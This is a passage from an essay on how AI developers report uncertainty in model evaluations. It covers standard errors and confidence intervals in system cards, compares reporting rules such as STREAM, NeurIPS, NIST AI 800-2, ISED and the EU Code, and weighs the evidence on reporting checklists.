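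Readers can sometimes estimate a standard error that a report leaves out if they know how many questions the test had. Anthropic's report described a private test of knowledge about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether it required reasoning or only recall. The report did state that the test had 33 questions. With one trial per question, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 8.7 points as an estimate of performance on similar questions, so a difference of a few points between two models would be very little evidence that one was better.

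### System cards in 2026

The most prominent claims in recent system cards are made in words rather than numbers. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated on its first page that none of the three new models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In September, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the models "meet or exceed" an earlier model's performance in cybersecurity, and that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cybersecurity tests.

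Of these claims, the one about the threshold needs the upper end of an interval, the one that says "meet" needs an equivalence margin, and the one that says "substantially" needs the size of the difference with its interval. A summary could give the difference and its interval in one line, as in this invented example: "Mythos 5.1 scored 12 points higher than Opus 5 (95% interval for similar tasks: 7 to 17 points; 200 tasks, five runs)."

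According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Fable 5, reported coding scores as averages over five trials at the highest effort setting unless it noted otherwise. Averaging rules out the possibility that Anthropic published only its best run, but readers also need the spread of the five scores and the number of tasks to calculate a confidence interval.

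Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' own cards instead of testing the models itself. This is cheaper, and it avoids the risk that a rival's poor elicitation lowers a competitor's score. But it repeats the mistake Feynman complained about, comparing results from two different sets of apparatus, and averaging over five trials doesn't remove the resulting bias. A developer could address this by retesting one competitor's model and publishing the gap between the two scores.

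Companies also change their tests after publication. In September, OpenAI (2026) added a dated note to its card for GPT-6 Astra to explain that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, so without the note, a reader who compared the Astra score listed in October with another model's score from August could mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

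### Effects too large to need an interval

Developers could object that intervals are pointless when a difference is obvious. For example, Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 scored about 31% on a hard coding test at its highest effort setting, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6% at every setting.

Whether chance could explain the gap still depends on the number of tasks. If each model tried each task once, the gap would be about 4.9 standard errors with 100 tasks but only about 2.2 with 20. The objection is sound for a large test, but readers need at least the number of tasks to know that it applies. Eisenhart's rules already allow for this case if the author says the random error is negligible.

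Systematic error can still matter when an effect is large, however, as the loose connector at Gran Sasso showed. When a difference is far too large to be chance, readers still need to know whether the two models were given the same test in the same way, which a confidence interval cannot show.

### What the rules ask for

Six sets of rules cover most of what an AI developer or evaluator might consult. Researchers wrote STREAM, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a checklist for submitted papers. NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its guidance in July, and ISED, Canada's innovation department and a member of the network, gives advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The sixth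 set is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | Status | Statistical uncertainty | Other sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | An interval or standard error; number of runs for full credit | Answer key, grader, safeguards, elicitation |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors must fill it in, but may answer "no" | Error bars, how authors calculated them, and what variation they include | Limitations of the work |
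| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Faults in the test; claims with suitable qualifications |
| International Network | Voluntary | Standard errors or intervals; several trials per item | Shortcuts, grader, serving faults, test recognition |
| ISED | Voluntary | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | Human checks of AI graders; conflicts of interest |
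| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Voluntary to sign, but supports a binding law | Internal validity and reproducibility | Internal and external validity |

In a footnote, the International Network summarises the EU requirement for internal and external validity. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. Developers would find it hard to demonstrate either without estimating their errors.

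Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which the Code helps companies comply with, is binding on developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. Those that don't sign must show the regulator in some other way that they have evaluated their models properly. This obligation mainly benefits the regulator, because signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

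NIST's draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has no such force. It describes its practices as preliminary, and NIST invited comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network's guidance still cited this first draft. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Judging by the quotations in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, it also goes further than most of the other rules by separating the variation between a model's answers from the variation between test items, and by warning that the usual analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and task environment. It also suggests publishing the result for each item as well as the total.

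### What an interval has to include

STREAM is the most precise of the voluntary rules, but a report can satisfy it and still mislead readers. To meet the minimum for item 4(ii), a developer must give a measure of uncertainty for each score, and the confidence level if that measure is an interval. For full credit, the developer must also state the number of runs and put the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, for an invented AI called Apex, is a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%.

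The model answer doesn't explain what the interval covers. Elsewhere in the document, the same mean comes with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the variation between the ten runs, the interval from it alone is

$$47.3 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{8.2}{\sqrt{10}} = 42.2 \text{ to } 52.4$$

This is almost the same as the published interval. So the interval in the model answer seems to measure how much the score would vary on the same questions (benchmark accuracy), not on similar questions (generalized accuracy). Most readers of a weapons test care about generalized accuracy. Another example in the document gives the same mean and interval for five runs instead of ten. The numbers are only illustrations, but developers will copy them.

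The 2024 NeurIPS checklist deals with this better because it requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars include, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. A developer could combine the two sets of rules by adding one sentence to STREAM's model answer: "The interval reflects variation between runs on these questions, not the choice of questions."

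ISED defines its interval as the range of scores to expect with a different set of similar questions, which is the second kind of variation. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, it gives a range from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval.

The post then compares this model with one that scores 87 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but overlap is a poor reason for it. If the models answered 830 and 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, the intervals would still overlap, but a paired comparison could show a very clear difference. Evaluators who follow this official guide may therefore dismiss real improvements.

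### The cost of repeated runs

Cost is a reasonable objection to running a long agent test many times, and the rules allow for it. The International Network recommends several trials per item but wants evaluators to balance the number against their budget. It leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" to the question about error bars if they justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would be too expensive to compute.

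That exemption is too generous for a test of a finished model, because a developer who can run the test once can calculate an interval for similar items. In the 100-item example, one run gives a standard error of 4.6 points and five runs give 4.0, so the four extra runs reduce it by only 0.6 points. The exemption makes more sense for claims about a training method, where each new observation requires training another model.

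A single run doesn't show how much the score would change if the same items were run again. Developers can estimate this by repeating only some of the items. If a test has 1,000 items like those in the example and the developer repeats 200 of them, chosen at random, about 24 will give a different result the second time. That is enough to estimate the within-item variance to within about 20%.

The Princeton researchers who commented on the NIST draft want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, not an option that evaluators weigh against cost. They want repeated runs mainly to show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, rather than to narrow the uncertainty intervals. Two agents could both complete 70% of their tasks, with one always failing on the same tasks and the other failing on different ones each time. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do,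 but it can't do this with the second, and a single run doesn't show which kind of agent it has.

This argument is convincing for agents that will work unsupervised. It is weaker for a test that only ranks models by their knowledge, where more questions are usually a better use of the money than more runs. ISED proposes that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risks and likely impact, and developers could choose the number of runs on the same principle. They can easily report that number, whatever it is.

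Some of the rules barely cover agent tests, where repetition matters most. The International Network's guidance leaves the special problems of agent tests to other documents. STREAM covers these tests and asks for the scaffold, the tools and the criteria for success, but its first version applies only to chemistry and biology. The audit also found settings missing most often for agent tests.

### What developers have reasons to withhold

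Some details of a test really are dangerous to publish. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding:

- questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks
- methods that got past a model's safeguards
- test items that could end up in the training data of later models

For the last kind, ISED argues that evaluators would have to hold back a large share of the items to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

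None of these reasons applies to the number of items, the number of runs or the confidence interval. Telling the public that a model scored 62% on 150 secret questions, with an interval from 54% to 69%, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The score itself may be sensitive in rare cases, for example if it shows which of several dangerous subjects a model knows best. But a developer who has decided to publish the score reveals nothing else sensitive by reporting its uncertainty.

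Developers can publish item-level results without publishing the items. A table could number the items, give a pass or fail for each trial, and mark which items share a source document. Other researchers could then calculate clustered standard errors and compare two models on the same items without seeing the questions. Such a table is less useful for finding biases, because somebody has to read the answer key and the prompts to judge whether the key is right or a prompt is weak.

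For that material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what the public, trusted organisations and the developer should see. Such a statement is useful only if it specifies what the outsiders checked. Readers learn very little from "An independent expert reviewed our test", but they can take a figure for the error budget from "Two outside virologists checked all 150 answers and found four errors".

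Companies can present commercial secrecy as a safety concern. A competitor might learn something from a description of a scaffold or an internal productivity figure, but publishing either would not endanger the public. Reports should therefore state whether each omission is for safety or commercial reasons.

### Whether reporting rules improve the science

A developer can complete a checklist and still run a bad test. Reuel and colleagues give other reasons to be sceptical of checklists, arguing that forms take a lot of work, duplicate what is already in system cards, and have seldom caught on. Their own system collects information automatically, but it can collect only what someone has published.

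Medical researchers have tested reporting checklists for longer. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials, first appeared in 1996, and many journals have endorsed it. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 studies of its effects, covering 16,604 trials, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

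The largest effect was on the reporting of allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Only 45% of the trials in endorsing journals described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Better journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT in the first place, and few of the studies adjusted for such differences.

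An experiment with a similar checklist had a more discouraging result. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested ARRIVE, a checklist for research on animals, on 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. They required a completed checklist for a randomly chosen group of manuscripts and not for the rest. None of the published papers in either group complied fully. Asking authors to fill in a form evidently wasn't enough, at least when nobody checked the form against the paper.

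The two findings are compatible, because endorsement can accompany better reporting without a form causing it, and editors may enforce some items more than others. Neither study measured whether the research itself improved. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that STREAM assesses how well developers report a test, not how good the test is.

A requirement to state an interval for AI evaluations would be easy to satisfy badly. A developer who treated all 500 trials of the 100-item test as independent would publish an interval about half as wide as it should be for similar items. A report that gave this interval and the number of runs would still get full credit under STREAM's item 4(ii). Reviewers can't detect the mistake from the score and interval alone, but they can recalculate the interval in a few minutes if they have the pass or fail for every trial, so the item-level table is more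 valuable than another checklist requirement.
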